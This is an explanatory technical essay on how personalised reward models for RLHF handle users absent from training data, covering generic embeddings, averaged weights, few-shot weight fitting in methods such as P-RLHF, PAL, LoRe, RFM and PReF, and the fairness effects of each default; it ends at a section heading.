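# How personalised reward models handle users who are not in the training data

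## Reward models with per-user parameters and the problem of a new user

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of large language models use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model so that its responses score higher. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and Lambert sees its main effect in style and in preferences that are hard to quantify.

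People disagree about style, but a standard reward model gives a response the same score for every user. A personalised reward model adds parameters for each user, learned from that user's judgements, so it can rank the same two responses differently for different users. A user who arrives after training has no such parameters.

### From comparisons to scores

The training data consist of comparisons. In a comparison, one person reads two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and picks the better one. Nobody writes down a score. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons, links picks to scores:

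P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for response A. If both responses have equal scores, the probability that A is picked is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded picks most probable. For each comparison, the training program computes a loss, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two, so pairs ranked wrongly by a wide margin account for most of the correction.

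Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one prompt whose responses score 101 and 100 and another whose responses score 1 and 0. The model makes the same prediction for both pairs, even though the worse response to the first prompt scores 99 points higher than the better response to the second. Researchers therefore measure accuracy within pairs, as the share of held-out comparisons in which the response the person chose has the higher score. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

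The trained reward model has two main uses. Reinforcement learning updates the language model's parameters so that its responses earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives this objective in full. Best-of-n selection generates several responses, scores them all and shows the top one. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) did this with up to 40 candidates per prompt. Best-of-n is convenient for personalisation because it can select different responses for two users from the same pool without changing the language model.

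A user-blind model makes the same prediction for everybody. Li and colleagues prove that when several people have judged the same pair of responses, the best-fitting user-blind model assigns each response a probability equal to its share of the votes. They call this majority voting. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority answer disappoints 49% of people every time, while alternating in proportion to the votes disappoints everybody about half the time. A system whose answers can depend on who is asking can give each person the answer they prefer.

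This argument depends on users actually disagreeing. Li and colleagues grant that a shared standard may be reasonable for factuality and safety, and Barreto and colleagues' analysis implies that where everyone agrees, per-user parameters don't help and may increase the amount of data needed.

### The shared part and the user embedding

Barreto and colleagues divide the parameters of a personalised reward model into a large set shared by all users and a small set for each individual. The small set, called the user embedding, is a short list of numbers that represents one person's preferences.

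The simplest version works as follows. The shared part computes K scores for each response, called reward features, and the user embedding holds K weights that say how much each feature counts for that person. The personal reward is the weighted sum:

r_u(A) = w_1 f_1(A) + … + w_K f_K(A)

Suppose K = 2, and suppose that feature 1 tends to be high for detailed answers and feature 2 for warm ones. (In practice nobody chooses or names the features; training finds them.) Response A has features 2.0 and 0.5, and response B has 0.5 and 1.5. With three training users, the embedding table and its predictions look like this:

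| User | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | r(A) − r(B) | P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| User 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 38% |
| User 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 56% |
| New user | no row | no row | undefined | undefined |

Training fits the shared features and the users' rows together. A comparison from user 2 changes the shared features and row 2, but not rows 1 and 3. A row's number is only a label. Barreto and colleagues need only a non-identifying ID attached to each comparison, and Li and colleagues number their users. So a newcomer cannot be matched to a row without some evidence about them, even if their tastes are exactly the same as user 2's.

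New responses cause much less trouble than new users. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traces the design to collaborative ranking, which approximates a large table of users by items as the product of two thin tables, one with a row per user and one with a column per item. For a language model, an item is a prompt together with a response, and there are far too many possible texts to give each its own column. LoRe instead computes the features from the text, so any new response has them, but it still looks up each user's row in a table.

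The per-user part is deliberately small because one person rarely supplies enough data to fit many parameters. Bose and colleagues, for example, had fewer than four training examples per user on average from PRISM, a collection of live conversations in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated responses from various language models. In LoRe's experiments, an existing reward model turns each prompt and response into D = 4,096 numbers, a shared matrix converts these into K rewards, and each user adds only K weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. Barreto and colleagues used a two-billion-parameter language model in the shared part and tested up to 128 features.

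Other designs keep the split but change how the two parts combine. In *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the shared part contains K prototypes, or typical preferences, and a user's weights describe a mixture of them. One version scores a response by its distance from the user's mixture. A new user has no mixture, just as they have no row in the table above.

### Two kinds of generalisation

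A personalised model can be tested on seen users, who contributed comparisons to the training data, or on unseen users, who contributed none. Both tests use comparisons held back from training.

Barreto and colleagues call success on new prompts and responses from users in the training data (seen users) *intra-user generalisation*. They call success across the whole population of interest, including people who supplied no training data, *inter-user generalisation*, which experimenters estimate by holding out entire people. Experiments usually split the data into four portions. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), for instance, divides users into equal seen and unseen halves, then divides each person's data into training and test portions. The seen users' training data is used to fit the whole model. The unseen users' training data is reserved for adaptation, which means estimating a new person's embedding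 after the shared part of the model is fixed.

A high intra-user score is weak evidence of good inter-user performance, because the intra-user test uses a row of parameters already fitted to the person being tested. The score can be high even when the shared part of the model has learned nothing useful for anyone else. Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many features may in effect become N separate reward models, one for each of the N training users. They also derive an error bound with a term that shrinks only when more people are added, however many comparisons each person provides.

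In some published results, performance drops steeply for unseen users. Chen and colleagues compare PAL with P-DPO, Li and colleagues' method, which trains a personalised language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. They test on a set of Reddit summaries in which a majority group always prefers the longer summary and a minority always prefers the shorter. On seen users, P-DPO with individual embeddings scores 91.04%, 32 points above the user-blind version's 58.91%. On unseen users, the two score 55.34% and 55.37%.

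On PRISM, where the preferences come from real people, the order of the methods changes. Bose and colleagues report that PAL scores 70.8% on seen users and 59.0% on unseen users, while a user-blind Bradley-Terry model scores 64.0% and 61.0%. Variational preference learning (VPL), which computes a user embedding from the person's comparisons, falls from 64.6% to 58.2%. Anyone who looked only at the results for seen users would choose PAL over the user-blind model, even though PAL does worse on new users. These are baseline figures from a paper whose own method scored highest, at 71.0% for both groups, so I would not rely on their exact values.

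Scores do not always drop steeply for unseen users, and on the four benchmarks that Xu and colleagues use, seen and unseen scores are often close. Their own method scores 95.7% on seen users and 95.5% on unseen users in PersonalLLM, which has simulated users, and 83.0% and 81.0% in Chatbot Arena, which has real ones. On Reddit summaries with 100 training examples per seen user, LoRe does better on unseen users (68.4%) than on seen users (65.3%).

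One reason for caution is that the two groups of people may differ in how predictable they are. On Chatbot Arena, Skywork V2, an off-the-shelf reward model with no user parameters, scores 80.3% on the seen group and 76.9% on the unseen group, although it treats both alike. A personalised model's gap between seen and unseen users should therefore be compared with a user-blind model's gap on the same people. PAL's fall of 11.8 points on PRISM still looks large beside the user-blind model's fall of 3.0. The other reason for caution is that every unseen user in Xu and colleagues' tests had already supplied some comparisons.

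### No comparisons, or a few

An "unseen" user may have given the system no comparisons at all, or may have given k comparisons after training ended. Most of the unseen-user scores above are for people who gave a few comparisons. The value of k averages about 4 in the PRISM test by Bose and colleagues and is 9 in their test with simulated users. Xu and colleagues allow 12 on Chatbot Arena. On Reddit summaries, both LoRe and *One Adapts to Any* allow 50. Xu and colleagues state that they study few-shot personalisation, in which every user provides some feedback, and not the zero-shot case.

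A comparison between methods can be misleading if only one of them has data from the new users. Chen and colleagues report that PAL is 91.63% accurate on unseen users, compared with 55.34% for P-DPO. They state that PAL first received 10 comparisons from each unseen user, whereas P-DPO's standard treatment of an unknown user requires none. Length determines every preference in those data, so a single choice between a long and a short summary is enough to place a user in the right group. Some of the 36-point gap must therefore come from the extra information, but the two scores aren't enough to determine how much.

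Recommender systems have long had the same difficulty with new users, known as the cold-start problem. Kusano, Abe and Takeoka (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Really Effective for Training-Free Cold-Start Recommendation?*, distinguish a "narrow" cold start, with no interactions, from a "broad" one, with about five or fewer. By their definition, a user with 50 comparisons is not a cold-start case. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, use the term for a user with no stored history, whose preferences the system must infer from very little interaction.

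A user with no recorded comparisons may still have other data. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes benchmarks that include a history for each user but no preference labels. Methods that learn only from comparisons have no user data to learn from on these benchmarks, though the history may reveal a lot about the person.

Designers have three main ways to fill the missing row:

- **A generic embedding.** The system gives every unseen user the same fixed embedding, which stands for shared or average preferences and requires no comparisons.
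- **Fitted weights.** The system keeps the shared part fixed and estimates the new user's own weights from a few comparisons, as PAL and LoRe do.
- **An inferred embedding.** A trained network or a language model works out a representation of the person from whatever is available, such as a few comparisons or a written profile, without fitting any new parameters.

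## One fixed embedding for every new user

A designer who knows nothing about future users can train one extra embedding in advance and give it to all of them. Li and colleagues built this fallback into P-RLHF (personalised RLHF), the framework behind their P-DPO method. Training users have the indices 1 to N, and anyone the system doesn't recognise gets index 0, whose embedding, e0, is the generic embedding.

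Each seen user's embedding is e0 plus a personal offset:

e_i = e0 + o_i

In the three-user example from the previous section, e0 might be (0.5, 0.5). User 1, with weights of (0.8, 0.2), then has an offset of (0.3, −0.3), and user 2, with weights of (0.2, 0.8), has an offset of (−0.3, 0.3). User 3's offset is zero. A new user has no offset, so the model scores responses with e0 alone. Response A scores 0.25 higher than response B, so the model predicts a 56% chance that the new user will pick A.

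The example treats the embedding as weights in a sum, one of two designs that Li and colleagues describe for reward models. The other is a soft prompt, a short series of vectors that the system places before the text's vectors at the language model's input. Their experiments use soft prompts, usually ten vectors long.

### The two-part loss

Every training comparison enters the P-RLHF loss twice, once under the user's own index and once under index 0:

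loss = α × L_i + (1 − α) × L_0

Both terms are the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section, on the same prompt, responses and pick. L_i uses scores computed with user i's embedding, and L_0 uses scores computed with e0. The constant α lies between 0 and 1, and Li and colleagues mostly set it to 0.5.

Suppose user 2 picks response B. With user 2's own embedding, B scores 0.5 higher than A, so L_2 is 0.47. With e0, B scores 0.25 lower than A, so L_0 is 0.83. At α = 0.5 the comparison contributes 0.65 to the total loss. Training on L_2 adjusts the shared part, user 2's offset and also e0, because e_2 contains e0. Training on L_0 adjusts the shared part and e0 but no offsets. This comparison moves e0 towards favouring B, and comparisons from people who prefer A move it back.

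Over the whole dataset, L_0 is the ordinary loss of a user-blind reward model, one that ignores who the user is. The generic embedding therefore amounts to a user-blind model inside the personalised one, and the two share most of their parameters. At α = 0 the offsets are not trained, and only the user-blind model remains.

At α = 1, the problem is that the loss includes no term for predictions made from e0 alone, even though e0 is still part of every seen user's embedding. In the example, adding (1, −1) to e0 and subtracting it from all three offsets leaves every seen user's embedding and the loss unchanged, but raises the prediction for a new user from 56% for A to 94%. A shift in the opposite direction lowers it to about 10%. The training data give no reason to prefer any of these values.

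Li and colleagues tried α = 1 in their response-length experiment. Accuracy on seen users rose by 2.5 points to 93.54%, but accuracy on new users showed "wild fluctuation" during training. It finished at 54.87%, less than half a point below the result for α = 0.5, so stability during training is a stronger reason to include L_0 than the final score. The common component also helped seen users a little, since their accuracy was about two points lower and improved more slowly when each person's embedding consisted of the offset alone.

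### Clusters and written profiles

P-RLHF also has a version for large numbers of users, in which each embedding is a weighted combination of K cluster centres:

e_i = w_i1 v_1 + … + w_iK v_K

All users share the centres v_1 to v_K. Index 0 has its own K weights, which the system trains through L_0. At α = 1 those weights would stay at their starting values, because no seen user's embedding contains them. With 1,500 users and embeddings of ten vectors of 4,096 numbers each, separate embeddings take up about 61 million numbers, while ten centres and a table of weights take up about 425,000. As before, every user without an index gets the same embedding, which is now a mixture of the centres.

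A new user may also come with a written profile, which might give their age and occupation or describe how they want the assistant to behave. P-RLHF gives the language model the generic embedding e0 followed by the profile text. New users with different profiles can then get different predictions, and e0 only has to cover the preferences that the profiles leave out.

Whether training prepares the model for e0 combined with a user profile depends on how L_0 is defined. In P-DPO, the index changes to 0 but the profile stays, so the model trains on the same combination that a new user with a profile will produce. For the reward-model version, Li and colleagues define index 0 as empty user information. Read literally, that removes the profile too, and the model would not see e0 with a profile until after training. They tested profiles on PRISM, but their results pool ten seen users with ten unseen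 ones.

### What the pooled comparisons teach e0

The majority-voting lemma of Li and colleagues also describes the target of L_0. If seven out of ten people pick A over B, the fitted probability of preferring A is 70%. That probability still reflects the minority's votes, but a system that always shows the response with the higher score discards them.

The proof assumes that the model can choose the difference in score separately for each pair of responses. But a reward model gives each response a single score, which it must use in every pair where that response appears. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general reproduce the vote shares of a population whose members follow different Bradley-Terry models.

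*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that, with unlimited data, the fitted ranking then follows a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another response from the dataset. This ranks two responses by their vote shares, but with three or more it can favour a compromise that few people strongly want.

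Shirali and colleagues give an example with three summary lengths and three equally common types of user. The first type values long summaries at 4, medium at 1 and short at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average value (1, against 1.33 for each of the others), but users prefer them in 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so they come first in the Borda count. A generic embedding fitted to these comparisons would favour medium summaries.

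The Borda count also depends on which responses the developers included. In another of the paper's examples, increasing a rarely shown third response from 2% to 4% of the alternatives makes the two main responses swap places in the ranking. More data of the same kind would not correct this.

### The average of the seen users' weights

Chen and colleagues suggest a different default for PAL, which is to give a new user the average of all seen users' weights. They compare this to the recommendations Netflix shows on a new account. The average needs no second loss term because it can be calculated from the table of weights after training. In their own experiments, they instead start an unseen user's weights at random values and fit them to that person's comparisons, so PAL's published scores for unseen users don't show how well the average works.

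When rewards are linear in the user weights, the average weights give each response the mean of the users' rewards. For the three users in the earlier table, A's lead is 1.0, −0.5 and 0.25. Their average weights, (0.5, 0.5), give A a lead of 0.25, which is the mean of the three. The same holds for reward features and for the version of PAL that Chen and colleagues recommend as the default. It may not hold when a nonlinear network processes the user's position before scoring.

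The default that averages the weights gives every training user equal influence, whereas the other default, L_0, gives equal influence to every comparison. Under L_0, a user who supplied 1,000 comparisons therefore has 100 times the influence of one who supplied ten.

Even with equal numbers of comparisons, the defaults can give different results. Suppose 70% of people value A over B by 1, and the other 30% value B over A by 3.

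| | Share of people | r(A) − r(B) | P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 1 | 73.1% |
| Minority | 30% | −3 | 4.7% |
| Average of the rewards | everyone | −0.2 | 45.0% |
| Pooled choices | everyone | 0.10 | 52.6% |

The average reward is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B. The pooled probability of picking A is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526, which favours A. These results differ because the sigmoid flattens out. The minority's preference is three times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the probability only about twice as far from 50% (45 points compared with 23). The majority has more than twice as many people, so the pooled probability stays above 50%.

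Shirali and colleagues argue that the average reward is the right target when one system has to serve everybody. A rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off type" depends on the absolute level of each person's rewards, which can't be inferred from comparisons. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem, and a plain average weights everyone equally. They point out that nobody can recover the average from anonymous comparisons. A personalised model has an advantage in estimating it, because its training data record who made each comparison.

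A hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows why strength of preference might matter. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms students who need the grant.

Whether averaging rewards would help those students depends on what the fitted rewards measure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 3 for B means that a person would pick B about 95% of the time, but people can choose that consistently even when they hardly care about the difference. PAL also requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which limits how strong any one person's preferences can appear. The average fitted reward of −0.2 therefore may not reflect how much people would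 gain from B.

There is some evidence of the disagreement in real data. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car, and estimated rewards for three political groups. The Borda count ranked the third of four answers first, although no group liked it best, while the average reward was highest for the fourth, "not at all likely". They selected this question, though they report similar discrepancies in other surveys. Survey answers are also quite different from judgements of chatbot responses, and none of these papers directly compares the two defaults on new users.

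### The limit on any user-blind prediction

In the 70/30 example, the pooled choices predict a new user's pick better than the average reward does. The pooled choices favour A, and always predicting A is correct 52.6% of the time. The average reward favours B, which is correct 47.4% of the time. No rule that ignores the user can do better than 52.6% on this pair, however large its training set.

Given each person's preference, the system would predict A for the majority and be correct 73.1% of the time, and predict B for the minority and be correct 95.3% of the time. Overall accuracy would be 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.953 = 79.8%. The remaining errors occur because people don't always choose consistently.

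Barreto and colleagues derive the general limit from a game. A player chooses between A and B, then the game draws a user at random, and the player scores if that user prefers the chosen response. Let z be the probability that a given user prefers A, and let E denote the average over users. The best strategy is to choose A whenever E z is at least one half, which succeeds with probability max(E z, 1 − E z). If the game reveals the user first, the player can choose separately for each person and succeeds with probability E max(z, 1 − z). The second number is never smaller:

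max(E z, 1 − E z) ≤ E max(z, 1 − z)

The inequality holds because, for each person, max(z, 1 − z) is at least z and at least 1 − z. Averaging over people shows that the right-hand side is at least E z and at least 1 − E z, so it is at least the larger of the two.

The two sides are equal when everybody prefers the same option, even if some prefer it much more strongly than others. Suppose the 30% in the example valued A over B by 3 instead of B over A. A user-blind model would predict A for everybody and be correct 79.8% of the time, and knowing the user would not improve its accuracy.

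The limit applies to any fixed embedding, including e0 and average weights. A written profile can raise it by letting the system make different predictions for people with different profiles, but the same inequality holds among people with identical profiles.

The calculation also applies only if new users resemble the training users. If the training users split 70/30 and the new users split 40/60, a generic embedding trained on the first group still predicts A, which matches only 32% of the new users' choices. This matters for any product whose early customers differ from its later ones, as in the Pell Grant case.

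### Who bears the error

A generic embedding does not serve all newcomers equally badly. Another lemma by Li and colleagues concerns two groups with different probabilities of preferring A. The pooled probability is a weighted average of the two, so it lies closer to the larger group's:

error for the minority = majority's share × gap between the groups

error for the majority = minority's share × gap between the groups

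In the 70/30 example, the probability is 73.1% for the majority and 4.7% for the minority. The pooled figure of 52.6% is 20.5 points too low for the majority and 47.9 points too high for the minority. If the majority grew to 90%, its error would fall to 6.8 points and the minority's would rise to 61.5.

As the majority grows, the generic embedding becomes more accurate on average but less accurate for the remaining minority. A single accuracy figure for all unseen users would hide that decline, so it is worth reporting accuracy by group wherever the groups are known.

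### When the fallback is good enough

The strongest practical argument for a generic embedding is that it works from the first message and needs no input from the user beyond that. Li and colleagues consider a non-personalised model's output the best achievable when nothing is known about the user. The inequality supports this view if the aim is to predict which of two responses a user will pick and the training users are representative. It doesn't establish whether the view holds if the aim is to maximise average reward.

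Another advantage of a fixed embedding is that a few careless answers cannot shift it. Developers can also test its predictions once, before release, because every new user gets the same ones. Adapting to new users can do worse than not adapting, as PAL did against the user-blind model on PRISM's unseen users.

Giving every new user the same embedding also does little harm where people agree. In the training portion of Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between generated images, Chen and colleagues counted 12,487 pairs that different users had labelled, and the users disagreed on only 701 of them. A model that ignores who the user is could in principle match every label on the other 94%. Chen and colleagues suspect that much of this agreement arose because the labelling instructions told people what to look for, so future users who follow their own tastes may disagree more.

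The case for one fixed embedding is stronger for factual accuracy and safety. Li and colleagues interpret e0 as representing such common preferences, and Shirali and colleagues add that one policy for everybody may be preferable in these areas, even if a system could personalise. Some users may prefer to be told that a false claim is true, but it isn't obvious that a reward model should learn that preference.

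A generic embedding cannot adapt to a new user's answers. A newcomer who has made ten comparisons has the same index as one who has made none, so both get the same predictions. Chen and colleagues criticise P-RLHF for this.

Even one answer from a new user can improve predictions for them. Suppose a new user in the 70/30 example picks B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they belong to the minority rises from 30% to 60%. On another question that divides people in the same way, the best prediction for this user is now B, with a probability of 68%, but e0 still predicts A.

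## Fitting a new user's weights to a few comparisons

To make use of a new user's answers, a system has to estimate weights for that person, often from a few dozen comparisons or fewer. The common procedure has three steps:

1. Train the reward features and the training users' weights together.
2. Freeze the features.
3. Fit only the new user's weights, using that user's own comparisons.

Three research groups proposed nearly the same method in 2025. Barreto and colleagues call theirs a reward-feature model (RFM), Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call theirs PReF. All three methods score a response with a weighted sum of K features, as in the earlier table of three users.

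### Training, freezing and fitting

For each comparison, let d be the difference between the features of the two responses:

d = f(chosen) − f(rejected)

The chosen response's lead for user i is w_i · d, which is short for w_i1 d_1 + … + w_iK d_K. Joint training minimises

sum over all users and comparisons of −log sigmoid(w_i · d)

and adjusts both the features and all N rows of weights. LoRe averages each user's losses before adding up the users, so people who supplied many comparisons don't dominate the features.

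The three methods differ in how they compute the features. For RFM, Barreto and colleagues replace the final layer of a pretrained language model with K outputs and continue training. PReF uses a network that takes the prompt and response together and returns K numbers. LoRe's experiments use a shared matrix, but Bose and colleagues also describe versions that add a small neural network or adjust the earlier layers of the existing reward model.

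The features have to come from training that distinguishes between users. A user-blind model gains little from a feature that half the population likes and half dislikes, because it doesn't help predict choices pooled across users. Barreto and colleagues tested this with simulated users. When they fitted new users' weights on the last-layer features of a user-blind model, the result was no more accurate than the user-blind model itself.

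Once training ends, the features stay fixed. A handful of comparisons couldn't improve a network with billions of parameters, and any change to the features would also alter the predictions for every existing user. Barreto and colleagues also point out that fixed features let a developer train the shared part on powerful central hardware and fit each person's weights locally on much less powerful hardware.

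With the features fixed, the k comparisons from the new user become k known vectors, d_1 to d_k. The only unknowns are the K weights in w:

minimise over w: −log sigmoid(w · d_1) − … − log sigmoid(w · d_k)

In the running example, a new user who picks B over A gives d = (−1.5, 1.0). With user 1's weights, B scores one point below A, for a loss of 1.31, while with user 2's weights it scores half a point above A, for a loss of 0.47. The fitting program can try any weights the method allows, not just the existing rows.

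### Why the fit has one optimum

This last step is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Its loss is convex. For a single comparison, the slope of the loss with respect to the lead t is −(1 − sigmoid(t)), which rises from −1 towards 0 as t increases, so the curve bends upwards. The lead is linear in the weights, so the loss also bends upwards, or stays flat, along any straight line through the space of weights. A sum of convex functions is convex, so the same holds for the total loss over several comparisons.

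A convex loss has no local minima above its lowest value, so a search that keeps moving downhill approaches that value wherever it starts. If the comparisons vary in all K features, at most one set of weights reaches it. But if the two responses never differ in warmth, the user's answers don't constrain the weight on warmth, and many values of that weight fit equally well.

Joint training doesn't have this property, because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown features. Suppose there is one weight and one feature difference, and a lead of 6 fits the data best. A weight of 2 with a difference of 3 gives that lead, and so does a weight of −2 with a difference of −3. Halfway between these solutions, both numbers are zero, and so is the lead. Training from different starting values can therefore reach different solutions, some of them poor. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the quality of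 their trained models varied a lot for this reason.

To fix this, they choose the starting values from the data. They arrange the recorded picks in a table with one row per user and one column per pair of responses. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to split this table into two thin ones, as in collaborative ranking. These provide the starting values, which ordinary training refines. The method requires different users to have judged some of the same pairs, since otherwise nothing in the table links one row to another.

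Another difficulty is that the scale of the features is arbitrary, because doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all predictions unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues found that either the features or the weights tended to grow large, which hurt later performance, so they added a penalty on large user weights. Training could still lower the penalty by shrinking the weights and inflating the features, but they report that it converged more consistently with the penalty.

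Barreto and colleagues accept harder training to make fitting new users easy. They think this is worthwhile while developers have plenty of data and computing power for training but little of either for each new user. Their other reasons for keeping the reward linear in the weights are that developers can add hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety or factuality, and that existing methods can adjust a language model's behaviour to any weighted sum of rewards without retraining it. The fitted weights can be used directly in one of those methods.

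### PAL's two versions

Chen and colleagues follow the same three steps in PAL but start from a different idea of what a preference is. In the version called PAL-A, each user has an ideal point, and a response scores higher the closer it lies to that point. The ideal point is a mixture of K prototype points:

a = w_1 p_1 + … + w_K p_K

A shared mapping f places responses and ideal points in a common space, and the score is minus the squared distance between f(response) and f(a). (The paper calls the distance itself the reward, so there a smaller number is better.)

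Suppose length is the only dimension, and response A is at 3 and response B at 5. For a user whose ideal is a, A's lead is

(5 − a)² − (3 − a)² = 16 − 4a

Response A leads by 2 for a user whose ideal length is 3.5, and the two responses tie for a user whose ideal is 4. The a² terms cancel, so the lead is linear in the ideal length a. Since a is a weighted sum of prototypes, the lead is also linear in the user's weights, which makes the fit convex again. Chen and colleagues derive the same cancellation for any number of dimensions.

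The derivation requires f to be linear. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, f includes a two-layer neural network, which makes it nonlinear, so the lead is no longer linear in the weights and a single optimum is no longer guaranteed. That might be part of why PAL-A took more engineering effort to optimise, though they don't offer this explanation.

An ideal point can represent a taste for medium-length answers, but a linear reward with length as its only feature always favours either the longest or the shortest response. Adding squared length as a second feature lets the linear reward peak in the middle too, because minus the squared distance between a response's length x and the user's ideal length a is −x² + 2ax − a², which is linear in x and x².

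In PAL-A, a person's ideal point is the same for every prompt. PAL-B, the default version, lets the target depend on the prompt. Each prototype is now a function g_k that takes a prompt and returns the kind of response that this prototype favours. A user's target is a mixture of the K outputs, and the score measures how well the response matches it:

score = f(response) · [w_1 g_1(prompt) + … + w_K g_K(prompt)]

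A user could then want a one-line answer to a factual question and a long answer to a request for a story. Multiplying out the brackets gives a weighted sum of K numbers, f(response) · g_1(prompt) through f(response) · g_K(prompt). These numbers are reward features, so PAL-B is a special case of LoRe's formula, as Bose and colleagues point out. Whatever networks compute f and g, the fit for a new user is convex because the reward is linear in the user's weights.

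| Method | What determines the score | Allowed user weights | Fit for a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | Weighted sum of features | Any numbers | Logistic regression |
| PReF | Weighted sum of features | Any numbers | Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights |
| LoRe | Weighted sum of features | Non-negative, sum to one | Logistic regression within those limits |
| PAL-B | Match with a target that depends on the prompt | Non-negative, sum to one | Convex, within those limits |
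| PAL-A | Closeness to an ideal point | Non-negative, sum to one | Convex only if the shared mapping is linear |

### Free weights and mixtures

RFM and PReF allow negative weights and weights of any size. LoRe and PAL allow only mixtures, which keeps every prediction within a fixed range. In the running example, let w be the weight on feature 1, so that the weight on feature 2 is 1 − w. A's lead over B is then

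1.5w − (1 − w) = 2.5w − 1

which lies between −1 and 1.5. The predicted chance that a user picks A stays between 27% and 82%, whatever the user has answered. A few careless answers can't push it any further. The condition that weights sum to one also leaves one number fewer to estimate.

Restricting the weights to mixtures means that no setting can represent some people's preferences. For example, a third response, C, has features of 1.0 and 0.4. Response A has 2.0 and 0.5, so it scores higher on both features, and every possible mixture ranks A above C. A new user who likes brief, matter-of-fact answers may pick C every time, but the model will never predict that choice. If the weights were unrestricted, (−1, −1) would score C 1.1 higher than A and give it a 75% chance of being picked.

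All possible mixtures of a set of prototypes form their convex hull, which is a line segment for two prototypes and a filled triangle for three. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL, whose prototypes are fixed after training, does not generalise to new users outside this hull. They suggest that a system could keep learning prototypes as new users arrive, but leave this to future work.

How many people this excludes depends on who was in the training data. Training places the prototypes, and it can put them further out than any training user. If enough training users like brief answers, one prototype may represent that taste. New users whose tastes few training users shared are more likely to be excluded, and a generic embedding also tends to serve them worst.

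Unrestricted weights can represent any preference that is a weighted sum of the features, including the reverse of what every training user wanted, but not a preference about something that no feature measures. If training produced no feature that reflects humour, no choice of weights will separate people who enjoy jokes from people who don't.

Restricting the fit to mixtures also doesn't prevent it from overreacting within the permitted range. After the new user picks B over A, the mixture with the lowest loss puts all the weight on feature 2, because that gives B its largest possible lead. The model would then treat this person as caring only about warmth, after a single answer. With any number of prototypes, one comparison moves all the weight to whichever prototype favours the chosen response most strongly.

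### When a few answers fit too well

The problem is worse with unrestricted weights. Suppose a user has always picked the shorter response, and the two responses have always differed by one unit of length. If w is the weight on length, each choice contributes a loss of log(1 + e^w). This loss is 0.31 at w = −1, 0.13 at −2, 0.007 at −5, and 0.00005 at −10. Making w more negative always lowers the loss, so although the loss is convex, it has no minimum, and fitting pushes w toward negative infinity.

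Without a penalty term, the fitted weights grow without limit if one feature, or a combination of features, explains every choice. With few answers, such a combination almost always exists. If the new user has given no more comparisons than there are weights, and the comparisons' feature differences are linearly independent, some set of weights explains every choice perfectly, even if the user chose at random. Barreto and colleagues tested 32 features with 10 or 30 comparisons per new user, so there were fewer comparisons than weights. Their adaptation objective has no penalty term, so any finite weights must result from something else, such as where the optimiser starts and when it stops.

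If all the weights grew in proportion, the ranking of responses and the accuracy would stay the same. But if the weight on length grows much more than the others, a slightly shorter response scores higher than a much better one. Large weights also make the predicted probabilities useless, because they are close to 0 or 1 after only a few comparisons from the user. In reinforcement learning, inflated rewards outweigh the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

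PReF keeps a new user's weights finite by adding the penalty (β/2) × (w_1² + … + w_K²) to their loss, where β sets the penalty's strength. (As printed, the formula for this step adds the penalty to a likelihood that the program maximises, so the sign should be negative.) The penalty makes the loss eventually rise in every direction and guarantees a single finite optimum, even when the user's answers give no information about some features.

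PReF's penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and a weight of zero means that the user doesn't care about the feature. Before a new user has answered anything, all the fitted weights are zero and every prediction is 50%. If the first few comparisons involve only length, the weights on other features stay close to zero. If almost every training user valued clear explanations, it would be odd to assume that a new user doesn't care about them.

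### A penalty towards the population average

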